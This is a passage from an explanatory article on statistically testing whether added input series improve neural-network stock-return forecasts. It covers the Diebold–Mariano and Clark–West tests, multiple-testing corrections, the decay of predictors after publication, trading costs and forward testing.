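The correction in the last step comes from Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*. It multiplies the statistic by

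$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of test days and $h$ is how many days ahead the forecast looks. The analyst then uses Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom instead of the normal distribution. For one-day forecasts over 1,250 days, the factor is 0.9996 and makes no practical difference. With 200 days and forecasts 20 days ahead, it is 0.90.

Longer horizons also complicate the standard error. Most of the same future news affects forecasts made on neighbouring days, so their errors are correlated, and the formula has to include the covariances between days up to $h-1$ apart. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) show in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* that the resulting variance estimate can be negative in small samples, in which case the analyst can't compute the statistic.

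The test also assumes that the average difference stays the same over time. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, show that if this average varies, the standard test becomes far too cautious. When two forecasts are equally accurate on average, a test at the 5% level should wrongly find a difference 5% of the time, but in large samples the standard test almost never does.

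### When one network contains the other

A multivariate network becomes the univariate one if the weights on the added series are all zero. The univariate network is therefore nested in the multivariate one, and the Diebold–Mariano test works badly for nested models.

If the index is useless, the larger network still has the extra estimation error described earlier, so its forecast error is higher on average. The test statistic then centres on a negative number instead of zero, which puts the larger network at a disadvantage in the test.

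*Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* (Clark and West, 2006) measured this disadvantage in simulations. In one design based on monthly stock returns, where the noise variance was 18, adding a useless input to a model trained on 120 months of data raised the squared error by 0.24 on average. Across 48 sets of simulations, a test that should wrongly favour the larger model 10% of the time typically did so only 0.8% of the time.

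Their remedy splits the daily difference in squared errors in the same way as the earlier formula for models trained on later data. If $f_1$ is the univariate forecast and $f_2$ the multivariate one, then

$$e_1^2 - e_2^2 = 2e_1(f_2 - f_1) - (f_2 - f_1)^2$$

The Clark–West adjustment adds back the last term, the penalty for changing the forecast, which leaves $2e_1(f_2-f_1)$. The analyst averages this quantity over the test days and divides the average by its standard error, as before. The test is one-sided, with a cut-off of 1.645 at the 5% level or 1.282 at the 10% level. With the adjustment, the 10% test wrongly favoured the larger model about 8% of the time in the same simulations.

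The adjusted test instead shows whether the univariate network's errors are related to the changes that the index makes to the forecast. If they are, the index contains useful information, but the multivariate forecasts may still be less accurate than the univariate ones.

Clark and West, for example, forecast quarterly US economic growth from 1985 to 2004, first from the previous quarter's growth alone and then with four lags of an index of economic activity added. With a training window of fixed length, the larger model had a slightly higher mean squared error, 3.93 against 3.89. Its Clark–West statistic was 2.07, which is significant at the 5% level. The activity index therefore almost certainly helps to predict growth, even though adding it made the forecasts slightly less accurate over those 20 years.

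For monthly returns on the S&P 500 from 1964 to 2004, they compared a constant forecast with one that also used the dividend–price ratio. With the same kind of window, the larger model again had the higher squared error, 19.57 against 18.92, and this time the Clark–West statistic was only 0.04.

The size of the change in the forecast doesn't affect the Clark–West statistic either. If the index moves every forecast ten times too far, the average and its standard error both grow tenfold, so their ratio stays the same. A series that passes this test but doesn't lower the error may therefore need more shrinkage. The analyst can shrink the change by moving only part of the way from the univariate forecast to the multivariate one, choosing the fraction on validation data.

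*Stablecoins as Dry Powder* (2026), a risk analysis of cryptocurrency markets, applies the short-sample factor. It then applies the Clark–West adjustment because its larger model contains the benchmark.

Clark and West's theory covers linear models, and they warn that parts of it may not carry over to nonlinear ones such as neural networks. Random seeds cause a more practical problem. The adjustment adds back the whole squared gap between the two forecasts, as if the added series had caused all of it, but two networks trained from different seeds give different forecasts even with the same inputs.

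Suppose an analyst trains two univariate networks that differ only in their seeds, and each one's forecasts contain random noise with a variance equal to 0.25% of the variance of returns. If the analyst labels one of them "multivariate", the Clark–West statistic over 1,250 days will average about 1.25 instead of zero and exceed 1.645 about 35% of the time. Averaging the forecasts of 20 seeds in each arm lowers the average statistic to about 0.28. An analyst can check for this problem by first running the test on two sets of univariate networks with different seeds.

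### How long the test has to be

A short calculation gives the number of test days that an extra series needs. Scale the returns to a variance of one and suppose that the univariate forecast is zero. The multivariate forecast $f$ is as good as the added series allows, so its variance equals the true gain in R², which this section writes as $d$. The return is $f + u$, where $u$ is noise. The difference in squared errors on one day is then

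$$(f+u)^2 - u^2 = f^2 + 2uf$$

Its average is $d$, and its standard deviation is about $2\sqrt d$ when $d$ is small. After $n$ days, the expected Diebold–Mariano statistic is therefore

$$\frac{d\sqrt n}{2\sqrt d} = \frac{\sqrt{nd}}{2}$$

The Clark–West adjustment adds $f^2$ back, which doubles the average to $2d$ and barely changes the standard deviation. The expected statistic is then $\sqrt{nd}$, so the adjusted test needs a quarter as many days as the unadjusted test to reach the same value.

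| True gain in R² | Expected Diebold–Mariano statistic after 1,250 days | Days to reach 2, Diebold–Mariano | Days to reach 2, Clark–West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 0.35 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.25% (running example) | 0.88 | 6,400 | 1,600 |
| 1% | 1.77 | 1,600 | 400 |

In the running example, the expected value of the Diebold–Mariano statistic reaches 2 only after 6,400 days of test data, or about 25 years. Even then, the statistic will fall below 2 half the time. To detect the gain with 80% probability at the usual 5% level, the analyst would need about 50 years of test data. The one-sided Clark–West test would need about ten years.

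These figures are optimistic because they assume the network has learned the relation perfectly. If it estimated the coefficient from 1,250 training days, the Diebold–Mariano statistic would be about a sixth lower on average, and the time needed would rise from 25 years to 37. Turbulent periods, when a few days dominate the squared errors, usually increase it further.

Clark and West's simulations contain a case close to the running example. They gave the dividend–price ratio a true effect on monthly returns and used 120 months for training and 360 for testing. At the 10% level, the adjusted test detected the effect 19% of the time and the unadjusted test 3% of the time. (They describe the true R² as about 5%, but the settings they list imply about 0.17%, which also fits the low detection rates much better.)

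So a non-significant Diebold–Mariano result over a few years is almost no evidence against a series with a small true gain. A statistic of 4 over two years is also suspect, because the formula then implies a true R² of about 13%, which is far too high for daily returns on a large company's stock. A data leak or a lucky search is a more likely explanation than a good forecast.

### Many stocks on the same days

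Instead of waiting 25 years, an analyst may test the index on 100 stocks over five years. This produces 125,000 daily differences, but the stocks share the same days and much of the same news, so they provide far less evidence than 125,000 independent differences would.

If the daily differences of any two stocks have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ stocks are worth about

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

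unrelated ones. For an index that moves all the forecasts together, $\rho$ is about the same as the correlation between the stocks' noise. With a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier pooling example, the 100 stocks are worth 3.3. The expected Diebold–Mariano statistic in the running example rises from 0.88 to about 1.6, and no number of further stocks would raise it much more.

An analyst who treats the 125,000 differences as independent gets an expected statistic of 8.8 instead of 1.6. If the two forecasts were equally accurate, this analyst would still find a "significant" difference about 72% of the time. Counting the stocks whose forecasts improved has the same flaw, because 70 improvements out of 100 may come from the same few lucky days.

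The remedy is to average the differences in squared error before testing them. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) averages them within each month, then tests the monthly averages with a standard error that allows for correlation between months. For stocks, the analyst can average the differences across all stocks on each day and run the test on the 1,250 daily averages. If the stocks differ a lot in volatility, it helps to divide each one's squared errors by its variance in the training period, because otherwise a few volatile stocks will dominate the result.

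When each stock has its own added series, such as its largest customer, the forecasts move less closely together than when all stocks share one index. The correlation between two stocks' differences is roughly the correlation of their noise multiplied by the correlation of their forecasts. If these are 0.3 and 0.2, the product is 0.06, and 100 stocks provide about as much information as 14 unrelated ones. Company-specific links are therefore much easier to test on a large group of stocks than a single index is.

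### An S&P 500 test with 30 runs per design

Sitaula and Opitz provide a good example of this kind of testing, although they compared their networks only with the no-change forecast, not with univariate versions. They tested 24 network designs with economic and technical inputs, training each one 30 times. No design had an average RMSE below the no-change forecast's 53.16 index points over the 966 test days.

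They also identify three practices that make such networks look much better in published work. The first is smoothing the test prices before scoring the forecasts, which by their estimate can lower the RMSE by 10 to 20 points. The second is leaving out the no-change forecast, so readers have nothing to compare the error with. The third is training a network many times and reporting only the best run, which they estimate lowers the RMSE by 1 to 3 points. They estimate that these practices together can turn a true average RMSE of about 55 points into a published figure of about 34, which looks like a gain of 30% to 40%.

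Their results show how reporting only the best run can mislead. The best LSTM design had an average error of 54.06 points, with a standard deviation of 0.56 between runs. The lowest of 30 draws from a normal distribution is usually about two standard deviations below the average, which here is 52.9 points. A researcher who reported only that run could say that the network beat the no-change forecast, although the design loses to it on average. The six designs for single-layer recurrent networks, which lack the LSTM's gates, averaged between 56.2 and 58.8 points, but one of their 180 runs scored 52.99.

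The significance tests used the averaged forecasts of ten newly trained copies each of the best LSTM and the best gateless recurrent network (RNN). In the table, a positive statistic means the no-change forecast was more accurate.

| Forecast | RMSE, average of 30 single runs | RMSE, ten runs averaged | Diebold–Mariano statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 53.16 | – | – | – |
| LASSO regression, best of five linear models | 54.63 (one fit) | – | – | – |
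| LSTM, 30 units | 54.06 ± 0.56 | 53.90 | +1.35 | 0.18 |
| RNN, three layers | 53.97 ± 0.31 | 53.71 | +1.15 | 0.25 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 54.62 for the three-layer RNN, which would put it behind the LSTM.)

Both networks did worse than a no-change forecast, though not significantly. This was despite the advantage Sitaula and Opitz gave them by choosing these two designs based on their errors on the test data.

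They rightly add that the test set is too short to show that the networks match the no-change forecast. In the published figures, the LSTM's average squared error was 79.5 squared points higher than that of the no-change forecast, and dividing this by the test statistic of 1.35 gives a standard error of about 59. With the same standard error, a network would have needed an R² of about 4% to beat the no-change forecast significantly. That is several times the highest value anyone should expect for daily returns, so this test would have missed any realistic gain from the economic series. A Clark–West test on the same forecasts would have been more sensitive to any information in those series.

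### Two significant results among ten

Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin tested eleven models on Google, Apple, Amazon, JPMorgan and Meta. Six were pretrained, and five were networks they trained separately on each stock. Ten times between August 2024 and February 2026, each model forecast a stock's next 20 daily returns from its previous 512, which gives about 200 test days. None of the models received another stock's data, so the study covers only the first comparison, a univariate forecast against a forecast of no change.

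They scored the models by mean absolute error and reported Diebold–Mariano tests for ten combinations of model and stock. Only two were significant. Chronos's error on Amazon was 8.6% lower than that of a no-change forecast, and the error of Moirai-2.0, another pretrained model, was 22.9% lower on Google.

The second figure does not fit the paper's own ceiling on predictability, an R² typically below 1% for daily stock returns. If returns and errors follow a normal distribution, the absolute error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{1-R^2}$, so an R² of 1% would lower it by only 0.5%. A reduction of 22.9% would require an R² of about 41%, or a correlation of 0.64 between the forecasts and returns up to 20 days away. Real returns have more extreme days than a normal distribution, but that can't explain such a large difference. The paper's text also describes the gains as on the order of 0.1%.

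The p-values are odd as well. A true R² of 41% should give a test statistic of around 5 over 200 days, but the reported one-sided p-value of 0.0421 corresponds to about 1.7. Amazon's p-value is also 0.0421, although its gain was less than half as large.

Dividing a model's error by one minus its reported gain gives the no-change error that must have been used to calculate the gain. The no-change error should be the same for every model tested on the same stock and days.

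| Stock | Model | Model's average error | Reported gain over no change | Implied no-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Moirai-2.0 | 0.989% | +22.9% | 1.282% |
| Google | KAN, trained on the stock | 1.347% | +0.7% | 1.356% |
| Apple | TimesFM-2.5 | 1.044% | −3.2% | 1.012% |
| Apple | Chronos | 1.209% | +0.7% | 1.217% |

For Apple, the implied error of a no-change forecast is 20% higher in one row than in the other, so the models were probably scored on different days. This also affects the paper's ranking. TimesFM-2.5 ranks first on Apple because it had the lowest error, but it did worse than a no-change forecast, while Chronos did slightly better than one.

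The results also depend on how the paper defines returns. Chronos beat the no-change forecast for Google by 19.5% with ordinary percentage returns, but lost to it by 4.2% with changes in the logarithm of the price. The two definitions should give almost identical scores, because they differ by less than 0.01 percentage points on a day when the price moves by 1.3%.

The 22.9% is therefore most likely due to a mistake in the data or the scoring, perhaps from comparing the model's error on calm days with the no-change error on more volatile ones. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin conclude that reliable gains over a no-change forecast are rare, and they call the two significant cases exploratory because they did not correct the p-values for the number of tests.

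### Correcting for many models, stocks and settings

If none of the models had any skill and the ten tests were independent, at least two would come out significant at the 5% level about 9% of the time. The true chance is probably higher, because most of the tests involved a model that had already done well on that stock.

Comparisons of univariate and multivariate networks usually involve more tests than this. Suppose an analyst adds an index to three kinds of network, each with four look-back windows, and tests each combination on five stocks, for a total of 60 tests. If the index is useless, about three tests will have a p-value below 0.05, and the chance of at least one is 95% if the tests are independent.

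The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 60 tests, each p-value must be below 0.05/60, or about 0.00083. This keeps the chance of at least one false positive below 5%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank $i$ a cut-off of $0.05 \times i/60$. The analyst finds the last p-value below its cut-off and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. On average, at most 5% of the accepted results will be false, provided the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. The table shows the four smallest p-values in an invented set of 60; all the others are above their cut-offs.

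| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00083 | 0.00083 |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.00083 | 0.00167 |
| 3 | 0.0024 | 0.00083 | 0.00250 |
| 4 | 0.0120 | 0.00083 | 0.00333 |

The analyst would accept only the first result with the Bonferroni correction, the first three with Benjamini–Hochberg, and all four with no correction. The two significant results in Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin lose significance under either correction.

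Correcting for multiple tests makes small gains even harder to detect. With 60 tests, a one-sided Clark–West statistic must exceed 3.14 under the Bonferroni correction. In the running example, its expected value reaches that threshold after about 16 years, compared with about four years for the threshold of a single test. Running fewer tests is usually better. The analyst can choose the network and the look-back window on validation data, average the five stocks' differences as described above, and run one test on the final period.

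Other methods for comparing many models account for overlap in their errors. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) uses the Diebold–Mariano test for two models and a procedure called the model confidence set for more. This procedure starts with all the models and tests whether they are equally accurate. If not, it removes the worst one and repeats the test until it finds no difference in accuracy among those left. With daily returns, most of the models will often remain, including the no-change forecast if it was among them at the start.

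The analyst can also use placebo series, rerunning all 60 tests with each of 19 time-shifted versions of the index. The largest statistic from the real index must exceed the largest from every shifted version. This method accounts for any overlap between the tests, but it requires training up to 1,140 more multivariate networks, not counting repeated seeds.

Out-of-sample testing itself gives some protection against chance wins. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) point out that a simpler model does better on new data unless the larger one is truly better, so a researcher has to search through far more models to find a chance win there than in the training data. But training another network now takes little computing, and a search over seeds, settings and stocks can easily involve hundreds of tries. The number of tests used in any correction therefore has to include the versions the analyst tried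 and dropped, as well as any alternative start dates for the test period.

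## Why measured gains shrink in later data and in trading

An extra series can improve forecasts in a well-run test, with statistically significant results, and still be useless a few years later. Its relation to the stock may have changed, or other investors may have found the relation and traded on it until it disappeared. Even if the relation lasts, trading on it may cost more than it earns. The largest studies of these problems use monthly or yearly returns, so the percentages they report are only a rough guide to daily forecasts.

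### Predictors of the market in later data

By the early 2000s, researchers had reported many variables in finance journals that seemed to forecast the return on the US stock market, such as dividend yields and interest rates. In *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Welch and Goyal (2007) tested them all in the same way on data up to 2005. They forecast the equity premium, which is the market's return minus the short-term interest rate. For each variable, they fitted a regression to the data available at the time, forecast the next year's premium, added that year to the data and repeated. They compared these forecasts with a benchmark, the average of all past premiums.

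The table gives R², corrected for the number of inputs, for five of the variables. The two middle columns come from a single regression fitted to all the years, and the last two from forecasts that used only past data.

| Variable | Fitted to all data, all years | Fitted to all data, last 30 years | Out-of-sample, all years | Out-of-sample, last 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend–price ratio | 0.49% | −4.80% | −2.06% | −15.14% |
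| Book-to-market ratio | 3.20% | −12.37% | −1.72% | −29.31% |
| Investment–capital ratio | 6.63% | −8.09% | −1.77% | −18.02% |
| Net share issues | 8.15% | −5.14% | −5.07% | −8.63% |
| Shares as a fraction of all new securities | 9.15% | −10.36% | 2.04% | −15.33% |

The regressions fitted to all the data included the last 30 years, yet they still did worse in those years than a simple average. A shortage of training data can't explain that. Either the relations changed or the good fit in earlier decades was luck. Only the last variable had a significant out-of-sample result in yearly data, and that result came from the oil shock of 1973–75.

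Critics objected that out-of-sample tests often miss real predictability. Welch and Goyal answered that a model that lacks data should forecast badly at first and improve as the data grow, but the models they tested did well early and badly later. Campbell and Thompson replied that many such regressions beat the historical average once the forecaster imposes weak restrictions on them.

A regression on all the variables had an R² of 13.81% in-sample and −139.03% out-of-sample. Much of this drop must come from estimation error rather than from a change in the underlying relationships. With a dozen inputs, the earlier formula for linear models gives an added error of about 170% of the noise variance for 20 years of data, and still 32% for 50 years.

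*A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) repeated the exercise with data to the end of 2021 and added 29 variables from 26 later papers. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant even in-sample, and half of the rest performed poorly out-of-sample. A few still performed reasonably well.

An earlier version of the study, with data to 2020, also tried simple trading rules. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *46 Possible Stock Market Strategies from Academics Get a Retest*, only five of the 46 old and new variables still predicted significantly, and none of the trading rules based on those five significantly beat buying and holding the market. This is a poor record, because the original papers had used most of the retest's data to find the variables.

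The coefficients often changed between the two halves of the sample. *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, lists 54 regressions with a coefficient for each half. The sign reversed in at least 19 of them; if the signs were random, about 27 would reverse. The coefficient for the variance risk premium, which compares the volatility implied by option prices with actual volatility, went from 1.03 to −0.08.

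A predictive relation that has weakened can later recover. The investment–capital ratio predicted poorly from 1975 to 1998 but has done better since. Its quarterly forecasts have an out-of-sample R² of 2.26% in the newer study, which is among the more convincing results.

Welch and Goyal's charts are easy to adapt to a comparison of two networks. Each day, the analyst adds the univariate network's squared error minus the multivariate network's to a running total. The line rises when the added series improves the forecasts and falls when it worsens them, so a gain that came from one crisis appears as a single jump. In the running example, the total should rise by about 12.5 over 1,250 days, but chance alone moves it by about 14 in either direction. The chart therefore can't promptly show that a small gain has faded.

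### Returns before and after publication

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tried to separate the effect of lucky findings from the effect of investors reading about them. They collected 97 variables that 80 studies had claimed could predict which stocks would outperform others. For each variable, they compared the returns in three periods from buying the fifth of stocks with the highest expected returns and selling short the fifth with the lowest.

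| Period | Average monthly return | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Original study's sample | 0.582% | 323 months |
| After the sample, before publication | 0.402% | 56 months |
| After publication | 0.264% | 156 months |

After allowing for differences between the variables, the estimated decline in returns is 26% before publication and 58% after it. The 26% is an upper limit on the part due to chance and selective searching, because some investors may have learned of a result before the journal printed it. The other 32 percentage points are the estimated effect of publication. Statistical tests rejected both the hypothesis that returns vanish after publication and the hypothesis that they don't change.

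The decline in returns was larger for variables with high original returns and for those built only from prices and trading data. Predictors based on one stock leading another are of the latter kind, so they may fade faster than average. Returns held up better in illiquid and volatile stocks, where investors have a harder time trading the effect away.

If the correlation in the running example also falls by 58%, from 0.05 to 0.021, the possible gain in R² falls by more, from 0.25% to 0.04%, because it is the square of the correlation. A network that keeps responding to the series as strongly as before would then do worse than one without the series, by about 0.04% of the variance.

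In *Anomalies across the globe*, Jacobs and Müller (2017) studied 231 such variables in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that most published effects are flukes, which should disappear in every market. The result suggests that investors who trade on research concentrate on US stocks, or that something else changed in the US market.

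One such change, unrelated to academic papers, was a reform of the ratings that the research firm Morningstar gives to mutual funds. The old system had led funds to buy more of the investment styles that had recently done well. Bendavid, Li and colleagues found in *Discontinued Positive Feedback Trading and the Decline of Return Predictability* that after the reform, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning weakened sharply, but only in the United States. An analyst can't foresee this kind of break from price data.

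### Have leads between linked companies faded?

The best-known lead between linked companies, in which customers' stock returns predict those of their suppliers, seems to have weakened. Pinchuk confirms the original result: buying suppliers whose customers had done well and selling those whose customers had done badly earned 1.22% a month with equal weights and 1.06% when weighted by company size. In data after the discovery, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Part of the effect also came from the general tendency of large stocks to move before small ones.

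The loss of statistical significance matters less than the drop in the size of the effect. The size-weighted version had a t-statistic of 2.8, which would fall to about 1.6 in a sample a third as long even if the effect had not changed. In a student thesis, *Analysis of Recent Changes in Supply Chain Link Predictability*, Ferment (2013) still found excess returns from 2005 to 2013, though with less statistical significance than before.

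Other recent studies find that information from linked companies remains useful. In the test by Huang and colleagues on S&P 500 stocks from 2011 to 2019, links based on the language of annual reports clearly beat both random links and links within industries. Standard risk factors did not explain the returns. Filtering the links with a language model also cut the largest loss from peak to trough from 10.47% to 7.85%. The whole test period came after the customer–supplier result became public, although the strategy relies on prices converging, which is not quite the same as one stock leading another.

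Newer evidence comes from the network described earlier that picks two leaders for each stock every day, which beat networks using only the stock's own past in data from 2022 and 2023. Neither study retests the original customer–supplier rule, so both findings can be right. A simple, well-known rule may have weakened while links that are harder to find still work.

When a multivariate network's profits fall in later data, the added series are not necessarily the cause, because univariate forecasts also weaken over time. Chalvatzis and Hristu-Varsakelis describe two machine-learning strategies for S&P 500 stocks with average daily returns of about 0.45% over more than two decades. In the last five years of their tests, up to 2015, one lost money and the other earned close to nothing. Rahimikia and colleagues found that all their models, which used only each stock's own past, weakened towards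 the end of a test running from 2001 to 2023.

### What trading costs take

Traders measure costs in basis points. One basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so 5 basis points on a $10,000 trade is $5.

Suppose a stock's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1.5%, and a forecast has a correlation of 0.05 with them. The analyst buys the stock when the forecast is positive and sells it short when it is negative. If forecasts and returns follow a normal distribution, the average daily profit is

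$$\rho\,\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} = 0.05 \times 150 \times 0.80 \approx 6 \text{ basis points}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of returns in basis points. When the forecast's sign flips, the analyst makes two trades, one to close the current position and one to open the opposite one. At 5 basis points per trade, a flip costs 10 basis points. If the sign flips on half the days, the average cost is 5 basis points a day, which leaves a daily profit of 1 basis point.

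Trading costs reduce the annual profit from about 15% to 2.5% and the Sharpe ratio from 0.63 to 0.10. The relation can then weaken only slightly before the profit disappears, which happens when the correlation falls to 0.042. If the relation weakened by 58%, the strategy would earn 2.5 basis points a day before costs and lose 2.5 after them.

Trading less often helps somewhat. The forecasts in this example have a standard deviation of 7.5 basis points, while opening and closing a position costs 10. An analyst who takes a position only when the forecast exceeds 10 basis points in either direction will trade on about 18% of days. The average profit falls to 0.6 basis points a day, but the risk falls proportionally more, so the Sharpe ratio rises to about 0.16.

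Slow-moving series cost less to trade on because the forecast changes sign less often. If the sign changes on one day in ten instead of one in two, the trading cost is 1 basis point a day. Yesterday's return on another stock is about the most expensive kind of signal, because its sign changes on about half of all days.

Rahimikia and colleagues show how much trading costs matter for a portfolio of many stocks. They subtracted 20 or 40 basis points a day from the return of the daily ranking strategy described earlier, charging every position whether or not it had changed. The 20-point charge equals the cost of replacing the whole portfolio daily at 10 basis points per trade. In a mixed scenario, they charged about 21 basis points for smaller companies and 11 for larger ones.

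The table shows Sharpe ratios for models that used 512 days of past returns.

| Model and training data | No costs | 20 points | 40 points | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, US returns | 6.39 | −0.47 | −7.32 | 0.16 |
| Chronos, US returns | 5.42 | −2.00 | −9.42 | −1.34 |
| TimesFM, US returns | 3.61 | −2.43 | −8.48 | −1.76 |
| TimesFM, global returns and company characteristics | 7.62 | −0.07 | −7.75 | 0.60 |
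| TimesFM, global returns and synthetic series | 7.07 | 0.06 | −6.95 | 0.71 |

At 20 basis points, only the last model stayed profitable, by a small margin. At 40, every tabulated model lost money. CatBoost's ratio of 6.39 came from an average profit of 18.6 basis points a day, so a charge of 20 exceeded the profit. The charge also applies to positions the strategy keeps, so it overstates the cost for a model whose rankings change slowly.

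The profits were also concentrated in the stocks that are hardest to trade. Among the smallest quarter of companies, CatBoost earned 126% a year before costs, or about 50 basis points a day. Among the largest quarter, it earned 1.4% a year, or less than 1 basis point a day. The small-company portfolio would remain profitable on paper even after the 40-basis-point charge, but large orders in small stocks move the price, and shares to sell short may be expensive or impossible to borrow.

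### Why lower error and higher profit can part ways

Chalvatzis and Hristu-Varsakelis give an example of a more accurate forecast that always loses money. A price starts at 101, then moves to 100, 98 and 101.

| Actual price | Previous price | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 95 | 102 |
| 98 | 100 | 92 | 101 |
| 101 | 98 | 105 | 97 |
| Average error | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Forecast B has a smaller average error than forecast A, but it always gets the direction wrong, while A always gets it right. Using the previous price as the forecast gives a smaller error than either but no trading signal.

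Scale explains much of the difference in real data. Let $k$ be the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the returns. If both average zero, the R² against a forecast of no change is

$$R^2 = 2\rho k - k^2$$

If forecasts have a correlation of 0.05 with returns, R² is 0.25% when the forecasts' standard deviation is 5% of the returns', zero when it is 10%, and −90% when the two are equal. Trading on the sign of the forecast earns the same profit in all three cases, because multiplying a forecast by a positive number doesn't change its sign. The ranking of stocks also stays the same if the model exaggerates every forecast by the same factor.

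This is probably how the pretrained model Toto, tested by Rahimikia and colleagues, could have an R² of −110.78% but a Sharpe ratio of 6.10 before costs. The opposite happened when they trained the public version of Chronos further on returns. Its error fell in most cases, probably because its forecasts became less exaggerated, but the forecasts also became much less useful for ranking stocks.

Trading costs can make the forecast with the lower error less profitable, even when both forecasts have the right scale. Suppose a univariate forecast has a correlation of 0.04 with the next day's return and changes sign on one day in ten. Adding another stock's latest return raises the correlation to 0.05, but the part it adds to the forecast varies randomly from day to day, so the combined forecast changes sign on about 29% of days. Daily volatility and trading costs are the same as before.

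| Forecast | R² | Profit before costs | Cost | Profit after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Univariate | 0.16% | 4.8 points a day | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| With the other stock | 0.25% | 6.0 points a day | 2.9 | 3.1 |

The added series does improve the forecast, but it lowers the profit. The analyst could keep the improvement by trading only when the combined forecast is strong, or by adjusting the position gradually. The comparison should therefore include the trading rule, chosen for each network on validation data.

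### Testing forward

The most reliable protection against all these problems is a forward test. The analyst fixes each network's inputs, settings, seeds and trading rule, then runs the univariate and multivariate networks every day and records their forecasts before the outcomes are known. The analyst can still retrain the networks, but only on a shared schedule set in advance.

Each forecast record should have a time stamp from a system that the analyst can't edit later. It should include the input data exactly as they arrived, because vendors correct prices and agencies revise economic figures. It should also include the price at which the analyst could have traded after the forecast and the quoted cost of trading. If a data feed fails, the analyst should keep that day's record with whatever forecast the forecasting system produced.

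An analyst can quickly detect large errors in the original test by checking later data. A real R² of 30% would be statistically clear after about 50 trading days. If a leak had produced an apparent R² of that size, as may have happened in the Chronos-2 study of technology stocks, the absence of a real gain would be obvious almost as soon. The analyst can also determine trading costs within a few months by counting the sign changes and observing prices directly.

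Small gains take much longer to confirm. In the running example, even if the relation stays as strong as ever, the multivariate network will be behind the univariate one about 35% of the time after one year and about 21% of the time after four. At 6 basis points a day before costs, the average profit takes about ten years to reach two standard errors. An analyst who drops the series after one bad year, or doubles the bet after one good one, is mostly reacting to chance. It is better to set the review dates and the rule for dropping the series before the test starts.

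Running the univariate network alongside the multivariate one makes a drop in accuracy easier to interpret. If both networks get worse, the market has probably become harder to predict, and removing the added series won't help. If only the multivariate network gets worse, the relation between the series may have weakened, or the added series' data may have changed. The univariate network can then replace it immediately, with a record already available for the same days.
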